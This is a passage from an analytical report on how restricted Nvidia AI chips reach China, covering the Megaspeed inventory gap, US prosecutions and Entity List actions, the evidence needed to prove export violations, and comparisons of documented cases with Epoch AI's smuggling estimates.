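Some of those chips may have arrived too recently to be running. Bloomberg found that one batch arrived in November 2025, but that most of the Blackwells had arrived more than six months before its report. Even without the later arrivals, the gap is at least 29,000 chips (half of 68,000, minus 5,000).

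The comparison assumes that the import records give the right number of GPUs. An analyst often has to calculate that number from the number of servers, and a mistake about the model could make the count wrong. Double counting is another risk, because a server that entered Malaysia and then moved to Indonesia could appear in both countries' import records. But even if every Blackwell appeared twice, there would still be about 34,000, far more than Nvidia's staff saw.

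A more serious uncertainty is whether Nvidia saw all of Megaspeed's sites. The data centres Nvidia described to Washington don't match Megaspeed's public account of its facilities or its private descriptions of its operations. Without an agreed list of sites, outsiders can't tell how much of the gap comes from data centres the inspectors never entered.

Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* reports that US officials had noticed a mismatch between Megaspeed's imports and its disclosed data-centre capacity. Comparing Megaspeed's power contracts with the electricity its GPUs need would show how many of them could have been running at its known sites. An eight-GPU server of the H100 generation draws around 10 kilowatts at full load, and a comparable Blackwell server around 14. If the 136,000 GPUs were split evenly between the two, they would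 fill 17,000 servers and need about 200 megawatts, before cooling. A site that size needs a large grid connection, which is much harder to hide than boxes of chips.

### What Nvidia said about the gap

Nvidia has consistently said it found no diversion, but its statements about the chips' whereabouts became less definite. In October 2025 its spokesperson John Rizzo told the *New York Times* that staff had visited that week and found Megaspeed "running a small commercial cloud". In mid-November Nvidia said the GPUs were "where they are supposed to be". By mid-December it said it had identified "substantially" all of them and planned to visit again.

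"Substantially" could still mean that many chips are unaccounted for. If Nvidia couldn't find 5% of the 136,000 GPUs, that would be 6,800 chips, worth about $230 million at the average import price.

The word "small" is also hard to reconcile with the imports. A company running 136,000 GPUs would have more than five times as many as OpenAI reportedly used to train GPT-4. Nvidia's description fits the few thousand Blackwells its staff saw much better than it fits the customs records. So Nvidia's account supports the view that much of the hardware wasn't in use at the data centres it visited.

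An Nvidia official told Bloomberg that staff had also inspected separate warehouses and confirmed that the hardware had not gone to China. The chips in the warehouses could be the ones missing from the data centres, but the official wouldn't say whether the numbers matched. Nvidia could have largely settled the matter by publishing both totals, ideally after checking the serial numbers.

### Where could the other chips be?

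Megaspeed may not have installed the chips yet. Servers take weeks to deliver, but a data centre can take years to build. The company also had a reason to buy early, because it expected to need permits from 15 May 2025. It could easily have bought more servers than it had room for.

This explanation becomes less convincing the longer the chips stay in storage. At the average price, 63,000 GPUs would have cost about $2.1 billion, and in a warehouse they earn nothing and lose value as newer models come out. A company that rents out computing power would be under great pressure to install or sell them.

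In September 2024 a BIS official had already found Nvidia hardware still in boxes at Megaspeed's data centre in Malaysia, according to three people who spoke to the *New York Times*. This worried officials because a company can show boxed servers to an inspector and then ship them elsewhere. But a data centre that is still being fitted out would also contain boxed hardware. Inspectors could have told these two possibilities apart by recording the serial numbers and checking them on a second visit.

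Megaspeed might also have rented space in a building that Nvidia didn't visit, or a customer might be running the servers on its own premises. Tom's Hardware reports that Bain Capital's data-centre business has removed Megaspeed as a tenant. If Megaspeed's servers were there, they must have moved or changed hands, so old inspection results would be a poor guide to where they are now.

One unknown site could be in China. In 2024 Megaspeed gave investors a presentation in Mandarin that mentioned a very large computing cluster, described only as being in "a specific area". Bloomberg found a Chinese company that used the same branding, claimed to have staff in Southeast Asia and advertised jobs near a site in Shanghai. The jobs involved restricted Nvidia GPUs. This is a good reason to look closely at the site, but the job advertisements don't show that any of Megaspeed's chips were there.

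Megaspeed also rents chips to Chinese customers. It leased capacity to the Chinese technology company Alibaba at many Southeast Asian sites, and a human resources manager told the *New York Times* that most of Megaspeed's clients were Chinese. Exporters generally considered such rentals lawful before the November 2026 rule on remote access.

Renting chips to Chinese customers explains how a company in Singapore could have so many connections to China without smuggling anything, so Chinese customers alone are weak evidence of diversion. But rental doesn't explain why the chips were missing from the data centres. A GPU in Johor that Alibaba uses over a network is still in Johor, where an inspector can count it. Rental could account for the missing chips only if customers were using them at sites that Nvidia didn't visit.

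The remaining possibility is that Megaspeed, or someone who bought chips from it, sent them to China. US officials suspected this for some of the hardware but had no conclusive evidence when the *New York Times* published its article. The customs records cited in the article cover only imports. According to Thairath Online, Bloomberg also found no clear evidence of illegal transfers. Malaysia's trade ministry took the same view in December 2025 but asked for any further credible information.

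These explanations could all be true, each for different chips. Megaspeed could have had 20,000 GPUs in warehouses, rented out others at sites Nvidia never saw, and sent some to China, so it would be a mistake to count the whole gap as smuggling.

### The rack in Shanghai

In November 2026, Bloomberg reported much stronger evidence about the Shanghai site, the Yangtze River Delta Project, a data centre with links to Megaspeed and its former executive Alice Huang. *Nvidia Blackwell Chips Found in a Shanghai Data Center* (Faisal, 2026) describes filings to Chinese regulators which show that two companies had installed restricted Nvidia hardware there.

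One of the two companies, Shanghai Shuoyao, had pledged a GB300 NVL72 rack, which contains 72 Blackwell GPUs, as security for a bank loan of 96 million yuan ($14 million). The filing gave the rack's serial number, which Bloomberg looked up in a public warranty database to trace the rack to the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte. *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center* (Bonifacic, 2026) also reports this.

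No import record for Megaspeed identifies a particular machine in this way. The filing could be wrong about where the rack was, since a borrower may exaggerate what it owns, but a bank has good reason to check the collateral before lending $14 million. The rack probably wasn't the only collateral. B200 systems on sale in China in 2025 cost up to about $61,000 per GPU, and at that price the rack's 72 GPUs would be worth $4.4 million, less than a third of the loan.

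The published accounts don't show how the rack reached Shanghai. Gigabyte said that it had shipped racks to Malaysia under an export licence, but the accounts don't identify Megaspeed as the buyer of this rack. They link it to Megaspeed through Alice Huang and the data centre. To show that it was one of Megaspeed's machines, an investigator would need to find its serial number on a Megaspeed invoice, packing list or inventory.

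Even a confirmed rack would account for only 72 of the 63,000 or more Blackwells that Nvidia's staff didn't see in the data centres. It would prove that some of Megaspeed's hardware had reached China, but it would be little help in estimating how much.

### The official investigation

The US government had been investigating Megaspeed for about two years before C4ADS published its report. The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) set out the main steps in a joint statement on 16 November:

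- In 2024 the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed for possible export violations, after its own monitoring for chip diversion had turned up suspicious activity.
- In May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed.
- In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list.
- In the same month, BIS agents and Singaporean law enforcement officials carried out an end-use check at Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive.
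- The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

An end-use check is an official visit to verify that exported goods are where the exporter said they would be and that the buyer is using them as declared. The departments don't give the result of this check, its location or the number of chips the agents saw. The presence of Singaporean officials suggests that it took place in Singapore. If so, the agents could have examined records and questioned managers, but they couldn't have counted servers in Malaysia and Indonesia. The joint statement also doesn't mention the 2024 visit to the Malaysian data centre.

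Nvidia had made its "no sell" decision and stopped selling to Megaspeed four months before Rizzo described the firm as an ordinary cloud company in October 2025. Nvidia told the *New York Times* that Megaspeed hadn't placed new orders for months, but didn't explain why. Its position wasn't necessarily contradictory, since it could have stopped sales as a precaution without finding any diversion. But readers of its public statements couldn't have known that it had stopped selling to Megaspeed.

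It is also unclear how Megaspeed kept importing after that. Aivres or another supplier could have already held servers in June 2025 and shipped them to Megaspeed months later, without any new sale by Nvidia. Megaspeed could also have bought from resellers. The suppliers' invoices would show which happened.

The Justice Department's takeover of the investigation became controversial in November 2026. Grunewald (2026) writes in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that Nvidia's top lawyer contacted Commerce officials after Singapore authorities detained Alice Huang, and that the Justice Department then took over. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department paused its own inquiry at the Justice Department's request.

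The order of events doesn't show that Nvidia caused the transfer. Prosecutors often ask another agency to wait so that two sets of investigators don't interview the same witnesses. The departments' joint statement presents the transfer as a normal next step after the end-use check. But they issued the statement partly to correct what they called inaccurate reporting, so they had an interest in how the transfer looked.

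The departments promised to act on any criminal conduct "that may have occurred". They had charged seventeen people in six semiconductor smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. But no charges against Megaspeed had been reported by 24 November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). Singapore's police were also still investigating.

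### The Entity List rule

BIS filed the rule that blacklisted Megaspeed on 23 November 2026. It covers seven companies:

| Country in the rule | Companies |
|---|---|
| Singapore | Megaspeed International, Swiftdata, Apex Enterprise Solutions |
| Malaysia | Speedmatrix, MSFusion, PT Megaspeed International |
| Thailand | Megaspeed (Thailand) |

Suppliers now need a licence to send these companies anything covered by US export rules, from AI chips to ordinary computer parts, and BIS will deny applications by default.

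The rule lists the companies because of a "significant risk" that they are, or will become, involved in diverting advanced computing goods to unauthorised uses or users. It contains no finding that diversion took place, and Bot Mutiny notes that the rule doesn't identify any chips that reached such users. The stated reason doesn't mention China, though many news reports do.

This wording reflects the legal test. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) explained in an earlier rule that it can list an organisation if it has reasonable cause, based on specific facts, to believe that the organisation has been involved, is involved, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved in activities against US interests. For Megaspeed, BIS relied only on the risk. It may have lacked proof of past diversion, or it may have had evidence that it didn't want to reveal during a criminal investigation.

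The decision to list Megaspeed still makes it more likely that there is a real problem at the company, because the committee that decides on listings can see licence files and intelligence that C4ADS can't. Its members come from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury. But companies have no right to comment before BIS lists them, so nobody had tested the evidence against Megaspeed in public.

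Not all seven companies are part of Megaspeed. Reuters identified Apex as a subsidiary of Alibaba, one of Megaspeed's customers. The rule includes neither a parent company for Apex nor a reason for listing it. Alibaba responded that Apex had never diverted restricted chips and that it would use all legal means to protect its rights and reputation. If Apex rented computing power from Megaspeed, both companies could have used the same hardware without sending any of it to China.

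Megaspeed has consistently said that it follows US export controls. In November 2026 it hired outside lawyers to investigate the reports about its business, which it said were not backed by verifiable evidence. If the lawyers count the company's GPUs, listing each one's serial number and location would make the count much more useful.

### Did C4ADS influence the listing?

There is no public evidence that *Covert Compute* led to the listing. The paper came out eleven weeks before it. By then, the Commerce Department had been investigating for about two years, and Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed more than a year earlier. C4ADS described the company as "already under U.S. scrutiny".

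C4ADS's earlier work may have had some indirect influence. The *New York Times* used its analysis in the October 2025 article, for the section on Alice Huang's and 7Road's business connections. Later that month, Senator Cotton's office sent the letter that drew on the article. The letter could have made the investigation more urgent, but it couldn't have started it, because the investigation was already a year old.

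The scandal over Jensen Huang's relationship with Alice Huang is a more likely reason for the timing. It led him to resign as Nvidia's chief executive and kept Megaspeed in the news throughout November. *US blacklists Megaspeed* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that BIS filed the rule on the day Nvidia reinstated him. The committee may have decided before any of this happened, since the rule doesn't give the date of its vote.

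## When does a paper trail prove an export violation?

BIS blacklisted Megaspeed over a risk, without identifying any chip that had reached the wrong user. To fine a company or send someone to prison, the government has to prove a particular violation. Public records can supply some of that proof, but the rest is usually in private messages, bank accounts and the government's own files.

### What the government has to show

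The Export Control Reform Act forbids people to violate US export rules, to attempt or conspire to do so, or to cause a violation, as the text in Justia's *Sec. 4819* (2019) shows. For a completed shipment of chips, the government has to show that:

- the chip was restricted on the date it moved
- US export rules applied to it
- someone exported, re-exported or transferred it
- no licence or exception covered the movement
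- in a criminal case, the accused acted wilfully.

The date of an export can alone determine whether it was legal. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes a group chat from around May 2023 in which three men allegedly planned to buy servers with A100, H100 and A800 chips for customers in China. The A800 didn't need a licence until that autumn, so a plan to export only A800s over the summer would have been lawful.

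A later change in the rules doesn't excuse an earlier violation. The Wire China points out that prosecutors announced a Houston smuggling case on the same day that Trump said he would allow H200 sales, and many of the chips in the case were H200s.

US export rules apply to goods in the United States, to American goods anywhere, and to many foreign goods that depend on American technology. TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, but the rules cover the advanced ones because their design and manufacture rely on American software and equipment. A record that reliably identifies a chip as an H100 is therefore usually enough to show that the rules cover it.

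An export leaves the United States, and a re-export goes from one foreign country to another. A transfer changes the use or user of goods within the same foreign country, so a sale inside China can be a transfer. BIS requires a licence for a transfer to an organisation on the Entity List if the organisation's entry covers the goods. A reseller could therefore break US rules by selling an A100 to a listed university, even if the chip had entered China lawfully in 2021. Nvidia's argument about old stock is a better defence for the original exporter than for that reseller.

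An exception is a permission written into the rules, which an exporter can use without applying for a licence.

Courts generally take "wilfully" to mean that the accused knew the conduct was unlawful, even if they didn't know which rule it broke. A clerk who sent an A100 to Hong Kong without having heard of the controls might have caused a violation but would not have committed this crime.

Prosecutors can prove an attempt or a conspiracy even if no chip was shipped, by relying on what the accused agreed to do and the steps they took.

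### Crimes, civil penalties and the Entity List

The government needs the most evidence for a criminal conviction and the least for an addition to the Entity List.

| | Criminal conviction | Civil penalty | Entity List addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A jury or judge, unless the accused pleads guilty | BIS, after a settlement or a hearing before an administrative judge | A committee of government departments |
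| How certain they must be | Beyond reasonable doubt | More likely than not | Reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts |
| State of mind | Wilful | Often irrelevant | Irrelevant |
| What they must establish | A violation, attempt or conspiracy | A violation, attempt or conspiracy | Involvement in activities against US interests, or a significant risk of it |
| Main consequence | Up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine | A fine or the loss of export privileges | Suppliers need licences |

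The criminal maximums come from the text of the act on govinfo. The University of Rochester puts the maximum civil fine per violation at $300,000 (before adjustment for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. A company that loses its export privileges can't take part in any transaction subject to US export rules.

Civil fines can be very large. Gerut reports that in February 2026 BIS announced a $252 million penalty against Applied Materials, an American maker of chip-manufacturing equipment, for shipping $126 million of goods to China through a South Korean subsidiary. The penalty was twice the value of the goods. The government also doesn't have to prove in a civil case that particular employees knew they were breaking the law.

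Under its rules, BIS can also add an address that presents a high risk of diversion to the Entity List. This makes it harder for smugglers to replace one shell company with another in the same office, but it could hurt a legitimate business that shares the address.

### What the C4ADS records can prove

None of the three kinds of record that C4ADS used covers every element.

| What the government must show | Purchase record | Shipment record | Ownership record |
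|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted on the date it moved | Often a model, but not the date it entered China | A date and sometimes a model | No information about the chip |
| US rules applied | Usually clear from the model | Usually clear from the model | No information about the chip |
| Export, re-export or transfer | A Chinese buyer, but no route | Part of a route, but often not the final user | A connection, but no movement of goods |
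| No licence or exception | No information | Normally no information | Sometimes shows that a licence was necessary, but not whether one existed |
| Wilfulness | Very little | A false description may be a clue | A hidden owner may be a clue |

The clearest example in the C4ADS fact sheet is CAICT's contract for four A100s, which identifies the buyer, the supplier and the chip. It is good evidence of a sale inside China. To build a case against the exporter, investigators would first have to find out who exported the chips and when.

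All Eyes on Wagner traced shipments of 24 A100s from Etron Vietnam to Hong Kong, and the records of these cover more of the elements. They give dates in 2024, a model, a sender and a consignee, but they don't show whether the descriptions were correct or whether BIS had granted a licence. The licence is the hardest element for outsiders to establish but one of the easiest for BIS, which could check its own files. The shipments were lawful if a licence covered them. Without one, BIS could consider a civil penalty even if the goods were only going for testing, but it would still have to confirm what was in the boxes.

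A shipment record and a purchase record can together show that a chip crossed a border and who its end user was, but only if serial numbers or a chain of invoices link both records to the same chip.

Ownership records raise a different problem, because an arrangement that links a Chinese company to restricted chips can be legal. Tom's Hardware reports that INF Tech, a Shanghai startup, got access to 2,300 Blackwell GPUs operated by a company in Jakarta. Lawyers considered this legal at the time, before the November 2026 rule on remote access. An investigator who knew only the user's nationality and the chip model could easily have called it smuggling.

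### A front company in Florida

Prosecutors can demand documents that C4ADS never sees. In November 2025 they charged four people in Florida over the scheme that allegedly sent 400 A100s to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Two of the defendants owned Janford Realtor, a Tampa company that had never handled any real estate. The Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) alleges that the company was a front for buying the chips, and that another defendant supplied them through an electronics company in Alabama.

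The indictment describes four exports. The first two allegedly delivered the A100s. Law enforcement stopped the other two, which involved ten supercomputers with H100s and 50 separate H200s. The government wants to confiscate the H200s.

A company register could have shown Janford's officers, and a researcher might have wondered why an estate agency was buying GPUs. Prosecutors also allege that the defendants created fake contracts, lied about the destination and never applied for a licence. These allegations cover the two elements that public records rarely document.

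Prosecutors also cite more than $3.89 million in wire transfers from China. If the money paid only for the 400 A100s, the price was about $9,700 each, a little less than the $12,000 that a public institution in Shenzhen paid in 2026. The total is therefore plausible for 400 chips, though some of it may have been for the exports that failed.

No plea or verdict in the Florida case appears to have been reported by the end of November 2026. In *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China*, Faisal (2026) counts eleven defendants and two guilty pleas across four cases, including the Florida one. The $974 million matches the combined amounts in the Florida, Houston, Super Micro and latest California cases. If those are the four, the two pleas came from the Houston and Super Micro cases, not from Florida.

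### Dummy servers in the Super Micro case

In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people connected with Super Micro: co-founder Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a manager in Taiwan and an outside contractor, Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes how the alleged scheme worked:

1. An unnamed company in Southeast Asia ordered servers from Super Micro. False documents presented it as the end user.
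2. The servers, many of them assembled in the United States, went to Super Micro's facilities in Taiwan and then to the Southeast Asian company.
3. A logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes.
4. The boxes went to customers in China.

Commercial trade data might well have captured the delivery to Southeast Asia, but it would have been much less useful for the onward shipment, since a sender who removes the markings from a box is unlikely to declare its contents accurately. An outsider would have seen a very large importer but no clear sign of where its servers went, much as with Megaspeed. According to prosecutors, the missing evidence came from encrypted messages in which the defendants and their associates discussed quantities, delivery locations in China and ways to deceive inspectors.

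The Southeast Asian company's purchases from Super Micro in 2024 and 2025 totaled $2.5 billion, and news reports often describe that whole amount as diverted. The Justice Department's announcement specifically describes only one amount as diverted, at least $510 million between late April and mid-May 2025. The full amount may be much higher, but a purchase total can't show that, even when it appears in an indictment.

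Serial numbers are less reliable than they seem, because the stickers can be moved. The defendants allegedly set up thousands of non-working replicas where the real servers were supposed to be. Some were in a warehouse during a Super Micro audit in August 2025. Before a later Commerce Department inspection, Sun and a broker allegedly used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto boxes and replicas, and surveillance cameras recorded the two men doing it. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) dates that staging to December 2025 and adds that Sun allegedly made false statements to the inspecting officer.

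An inspector who compares stickers with a list would find that everything matches. Switching on a sample of the servers and reading their serial numbers electronically would be a much better test, because a replica can't run.

On 8 October 2026 Sun pleaded guilty to four conspiracy counts, covering export violations, smuggling, defrauding the United States and obstruction of justice. He made a deal with prosecutors and will be sentenced in September 2027, according to Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and the Taiwan manager has not appeared in court. Patel (2026), in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, reports that the court has moved Liaw's trial to March 2027.

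Sun's plea makes it very likely that a conspiracy existed, but it doesn't establish who else took part. If Sun testifies against Liaw, the defence can point out that a defendant awaiting sentence has a strong reason to help the government. Super Micro is not a defendant, and said in August that its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme.

### A case built on messages

The three men in the 2023 group chat face charges in Georgia, although neither of their known orders went through. The Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* describes an October 2023 order, worth about $170 million, for 750 servers, 600 of which contained a restricted chip. One of the men, claiming to act for a company in Thailand, certified that the servers were not destined for China. He later paid more than $20 million towards the order.

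The seller grew suspicious in January 2024, when he asked it to include the other two men in an email about its compliance review. One of them had a company in China, and he did not ask it to include anyone from the Thai company. The chip's manufacturer then tried and failed to verify the Thai end user. An order for 500 more servers, in the name of another Thai company, also failed.

No servers moved, so customs records contain nothing about these orders. The case depends on what the men allegedly intended, and their messages are unusually direct about it. They discussed what the chips were worth in China, and one claimed to have faked company material weeks earlier. In March 2024, another drafted a pitch that mentioned Chinese customers and received the reply "DO NOT MENTION ANYTHING ABOUT CHINA." The person who replied explained that mentioning China would attract the US government's attention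 to an embargo violation.

That explanation matters more than the instruction to leave China out, because a cautious businessman might give that instruction for many reasons. If the message is genuine and prosecutors quoted it fairly, it is strong evidence that its sender knew the plan was unlawful, but weaker evidence of what the other two men knew.

These are allegations in criminal complaints, which prosecutors can file before a grand jury approves an indictment. Gerut reported in May 2026 that the government had until June to decide on formal charges.

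### What seized goods and witnesses add

The Houston case shows how other kinds of evidence can supply what a paper trail lacks. Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities. The Justice Department says Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of chips. Two other men have pleaded not guilty.

Workers in warehouses around New York allegedly covered Nvidia's labels with the invented brand name "SANDKYAN", and the exporters declared the goods as "adapters" before sending them to Canada. A search of trade data for "H100" or "Nvidia" would have missed these shipments. Investigators got round the false paperwork in several ways:

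- Agents seized a shipment in Atlanta in February 2025, so they could compare the hardware with its documents.
- An undercover agent watched workers change the labels at a New Jersey warehouse, according to CyberScoop.
- A worker told investigators that the instructions came through an encrypted group chat and that the pay was in cash.
- Agents secretly removed the GPUs from the warehouse, and the group apparently believed that thieves had taken them. Someone linked to the buyer offered the undercover agent a $1 million ransom, and a team came to check that the relabelled goods were really Nvidia chips.

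Seized hardware is the best evidence of what a shipment contained, but it doesn't show who knew about the rules. A worker can explain who gave the orders but may not know which chip was in the box. Invoices and bank records connect the goods to a buyer if the documents are genuine.

Many of the documents in these cases, including contracts, end-user certificates, labels and customs descriptions, allegedly contained false information to hide that the chips were going to China. Once investigators have other evidence of the real destination, the false documents suggest that someone knew there was something to hide.

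### Have public records started a case?

In the Houston investigation, a tip led agents to the New Jersey warehouse. They "received information" about Nvidia GPUs destined for China, and an undercover agent arrived two days later. When the Justice Department announced the Florida, Super Micro and Georgia cases, it didn't say that procurement notices or commercial trade data had started them. Investigators may still have used such records, since prosecutors rarely explain how a case began. The Megaspeed inquiry began with the Commerce Department's own monitoring.

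Public records helped explain the Houston case after it reached court. Court documents identified one buyer as a Hong Kong logistics company, which on paper belonged to one person. The Wire China found that someone had set up the company's website with an email address from a Shenzhen logistics company. A supplier's regulatory filings also described the Hong Kong firm as a subsidiary of the Shenzhen one.

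These records make it likely that the two companies worked closely together. They don't establish ownership, because the supplier could have been mistaken and a business partner might register a website as a favour. But they would give an investigator good reason to request bank records and messages from both.

Court cases also take much longer than public reports. David Rybicki, a lawyer who defends companies in such investigations, told Gerut that most take years to develop. So the lack of charges after *Covert Compute* is weak evidence that its findings were wrong.

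### The cost of naming the wrong company

An accusation can damage a company long before a court tests it. Super Micro's shares plunged the day after prosecutors announced charges against its co-founder, according to Bloomberg's *Super Micro Co-Founder Charged With Smuggling, Departs Board* (2026). The Next Web's *The Thai end of the Supermicro chip-smuggling case has a name* (2026) reports that the shares fell roughly a third over the following months, although prosecutors hadn't charged the company.

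Prosecutors also did not name the Southeast Asian buyer in the indictment. Bloomberg's anonymous sources later identified it as an AI company in Bangkok, which had not been charged when The Next Web repeated the claim. If the sources were wrong, the company would find it very hard to undo the damage, since it couldn't question them or see the evidence.

Individuals have fewer ways to defend themselves. Fortune (2025) reports that a company withdrew a job offer to one of the defendants after the Florida arrests. In November 2026 a short seller, an investor who profits when a share price falls, linked a former Nvidia executive to the Super Micro affair through an alleged personal connection. International Business Times' *Short Seller Raises Questions About Nvidia's Former Top Sales Executive* (2026) describes the connection as unverified. Even if it were real, it wouldn't show that the executive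 knew about any diversion.

Open-source investigators can make similar mistakes, such as confusing two people with the same name or treating a freight forwarder as the buyer. C4ADS reduces this risk by limiting what it claims about named companies. It discusses Megaspeed's owners and CAICT's supplier without accusing either company of breaking US law.

C4ADS is less careful in some of its general claims, such as its description of all 50 shipments as "diverted". In the fact sheet, it also accuses universities of "obscuring ties to intelligence and military entities", but its source for Peking University's defence ties is a public database of Chinese universities. The database's compilers may have pieced together links that the university doesn't advertise, but the citation doesn't show that the university hid them. In 2024 C4ADS described Chinese purchases as "flying in the face of" US controls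 without establishing who had exported the chips or when.

If a supplier was awarded a contract, it is fair to say that it sold restricted chips to a Chinese university. Saying that it smuggled them would also require evidence of how the chips crossed the border and what the supplier knew.

Excessive caution also does harm, because a seller can't act on a warning that nobody publishes. Under US export rules, being aware that something is highly probable counts as a form of knowledge. If a distributor reads credible evidence that a company forwards chips to China and then sells to that company, the distributor will find it harder to plead ignorance. *Covert Compute* could therefore help the government prove what a seller knew in a later case, even if the report can't prove that any of the shipments it describes were illegal.

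## How much diversion do public records capture?

A court case can establish what happened to particular chips, but not how many reached China in total. C4ADS doesn't estimate the total either. It counted what it found in public records and said the result "almost certainly" understates the real volume.

### When is a count a lower bound?

A count of documented cases leaves out undocumented ones, so it is a minimum, but only if each case is sound. If an investigator lists 100 diverted chips but 30 of them entered China lawfully before the controls, the records establish only 70 diversions. C4ADS's count could contain errors of this kind if a university bought old stock, or if one chip appears among both the shipments and the purchases.

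C4ADS can still be right that the total is higher if the chips it missed outnumber the ones it counted wrongly, and other evidence makes that nearly certain. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing power, reports that the plea deal in the Houston case indicates that 1,776 H100s reached China. That case alone involved more chips than C4ADS's entire count, which would be at most about 1,100 if all 50 shipments held only A100s.

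C4ADS gives reasons to expect an undercount, but they don't show how large it is. If universities had bought chips throughout 2023, 2024 and 2025 at the same rate as in the six and a half months C4ADS examined, the total would rise from 56 to about 310, which is still small. Nobody knows how many documents leave out the chip's name.

C4ADS also argues that finding any such cases in open records indicates a larger problem. But Chinese public bodies have little reason to hide these purchases, so some would appear in the records whether the rest of the trade was large or small. The argument would be persuasive if the buyers were trying to hide, because one purchase exposed by carelessness would then suggest many others that stayed hidden.

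### How the count compares with an estimate of the total

Epoch AI estimates, with 90% confidence, that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate is 660,000. An H100-equivalent expresses a chip's computing power as a number of H100s. By TPP, an A100 counts as a little under a third of an H100, and a B200 as about 2.3 H100s.

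C4ADS's summary gives the value of the 50 shipments, $13.4 million, but not the number of chips. The 56 chips in the purchasing records cost about $30,000 each on average. At that price, the shipments would contain about 440 chips, bringing the total with those 56 to roughly 500. If each was equivalent to one H100, they would make up 0.17% of Epoch AI's low estimate and less than 0.08% of its median.

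The result depends on what was in the shipments:

| If the 50 shipments held only | Price per chip | Chips | H100-equivalents | Share of Epoch AI's low estimate, with the 56 chips added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100s | $12,000 | 1,100 | 350 | 0.14% |
| Chips at the C4ADS purchasing average | $30,000 | 440 | 440, if each equals an H100 | 0.17% |
| H100s | $38,000 | 350 | 350 | 0.14% |
| B200s | $61,000 | 220 | 500 | 0.19% |
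| RTX 4090 gaming cards | $3,000 (assumed) | 4,500 | 1,500 | 0.54% |

The share changes little if the chips are older models. An A100 costs about a third as much as an H100 and has about a third of the computing power, so $13.4 million buys roughly the same computing power either way. Gaming cards would raise the share the most, because they offer more calculating speed for the money. But Epoch AI's list of cases contains no gaming cards, so the gaming-card row compares different kinds of goods.

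Epoch AI also gives its estimate as a number of chips, which avoids the conversion. Its median is 466,000 and its low estimate is 211,000, and 500 chips are 0.24% of the low estimate. By any of these methods, C4ADS documented well under 1% of what Epoch AI thinks China received. The implication that the true figure is hundreds of times C4ADS's count comes entirely from Epoch AI's estimate, so its accuracy depends on Epoch AI's method.

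### How Epoch AI made its estimate

Epoch AI estimated the same quantity in two ways. One uses evidence of diversion, or how chips leave lawful supply chains outside China. The other uses evidence of resale, or how many smuggled chips sellers inside China handle. Every smuggled chip has to go through both stages, so the two estimates should roughly agree.

Both calculations are Monte Carlo simulations. For each uncertain input, such as the share of smuggling that anyone has detected, the researchers choose a range of plausible values. A computer picks a random value from each range, calculates the total and repeats this many times. The median is the middle result, and the 90% interval leaves out the lowest and highest 5%. Because the researchers choose the ranges, the interval reflects their judgement about the inputs and isn't a margin of error like a survey's.

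For the diversion side, Epoch AI collected allegations from indictments and news investigations in 2024 and 2025. They add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Most of that comes from two cases:

| Case | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | About 80,000 | About 141,000 |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | About 111,000 |
| Ten others | About 27,000 | About 30,000 |

A simplified version of the calculation, using the middle of each range, shows how Epoch AI gets from there to a total:

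1. Reduce the two big cases, because some of those chips may never have reached China. Epoch AI assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion of Super Micro servers were diverted, and between none and all of the 50,000 Megaspeed chips. The midpoints bring the total down to about 190,000 H100-equivalents.
2. Multiply by 0.8, since Epoch AI expects about a fifth of the reporting to be wrong or exaggerated. That leaves about 150,000.
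3. Divide by 0.25, because Epoch AI's median assumption is that only a quarter of smuggling has been detected. The result is about 610,000.

Epoch AI's full simulation gives a median of 530,000 for this side, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

The resale side multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. Epoch AI assumed between 38 and 150 sellers for 2024, and a wider range of 20 to 200 for 2025 because fewer reporters had counted them. It generally assumed each seller handled between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. It then increased the result to account for buyers who arrange their own imports instead of using these sellers. This side has a median of 700,000 and an even wider interval, from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

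Epoch AI averaged the diversion and resale estimates, giving more weight to diversion. The combined median of 660,000 is nonetheless closer to the resale figure, because both simulations produce a few very high totals, and averaging one of those with an ordinary total from the other simulation still gives a high number.

Averaging also narrowed the interval and raised its lower end to 290,000, above the lower end of either side alone. The narrowing would be justified if the errors on the two sides were unrelated, but both sides rely on some of the same news reports, and five cases appear in both of Epoch AI's tables. So 290,000 may be too high for a cautious minimum. Using 180,000 instead would raise C4ADS's share to about 0.3%.

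### Which assumptions matter most?

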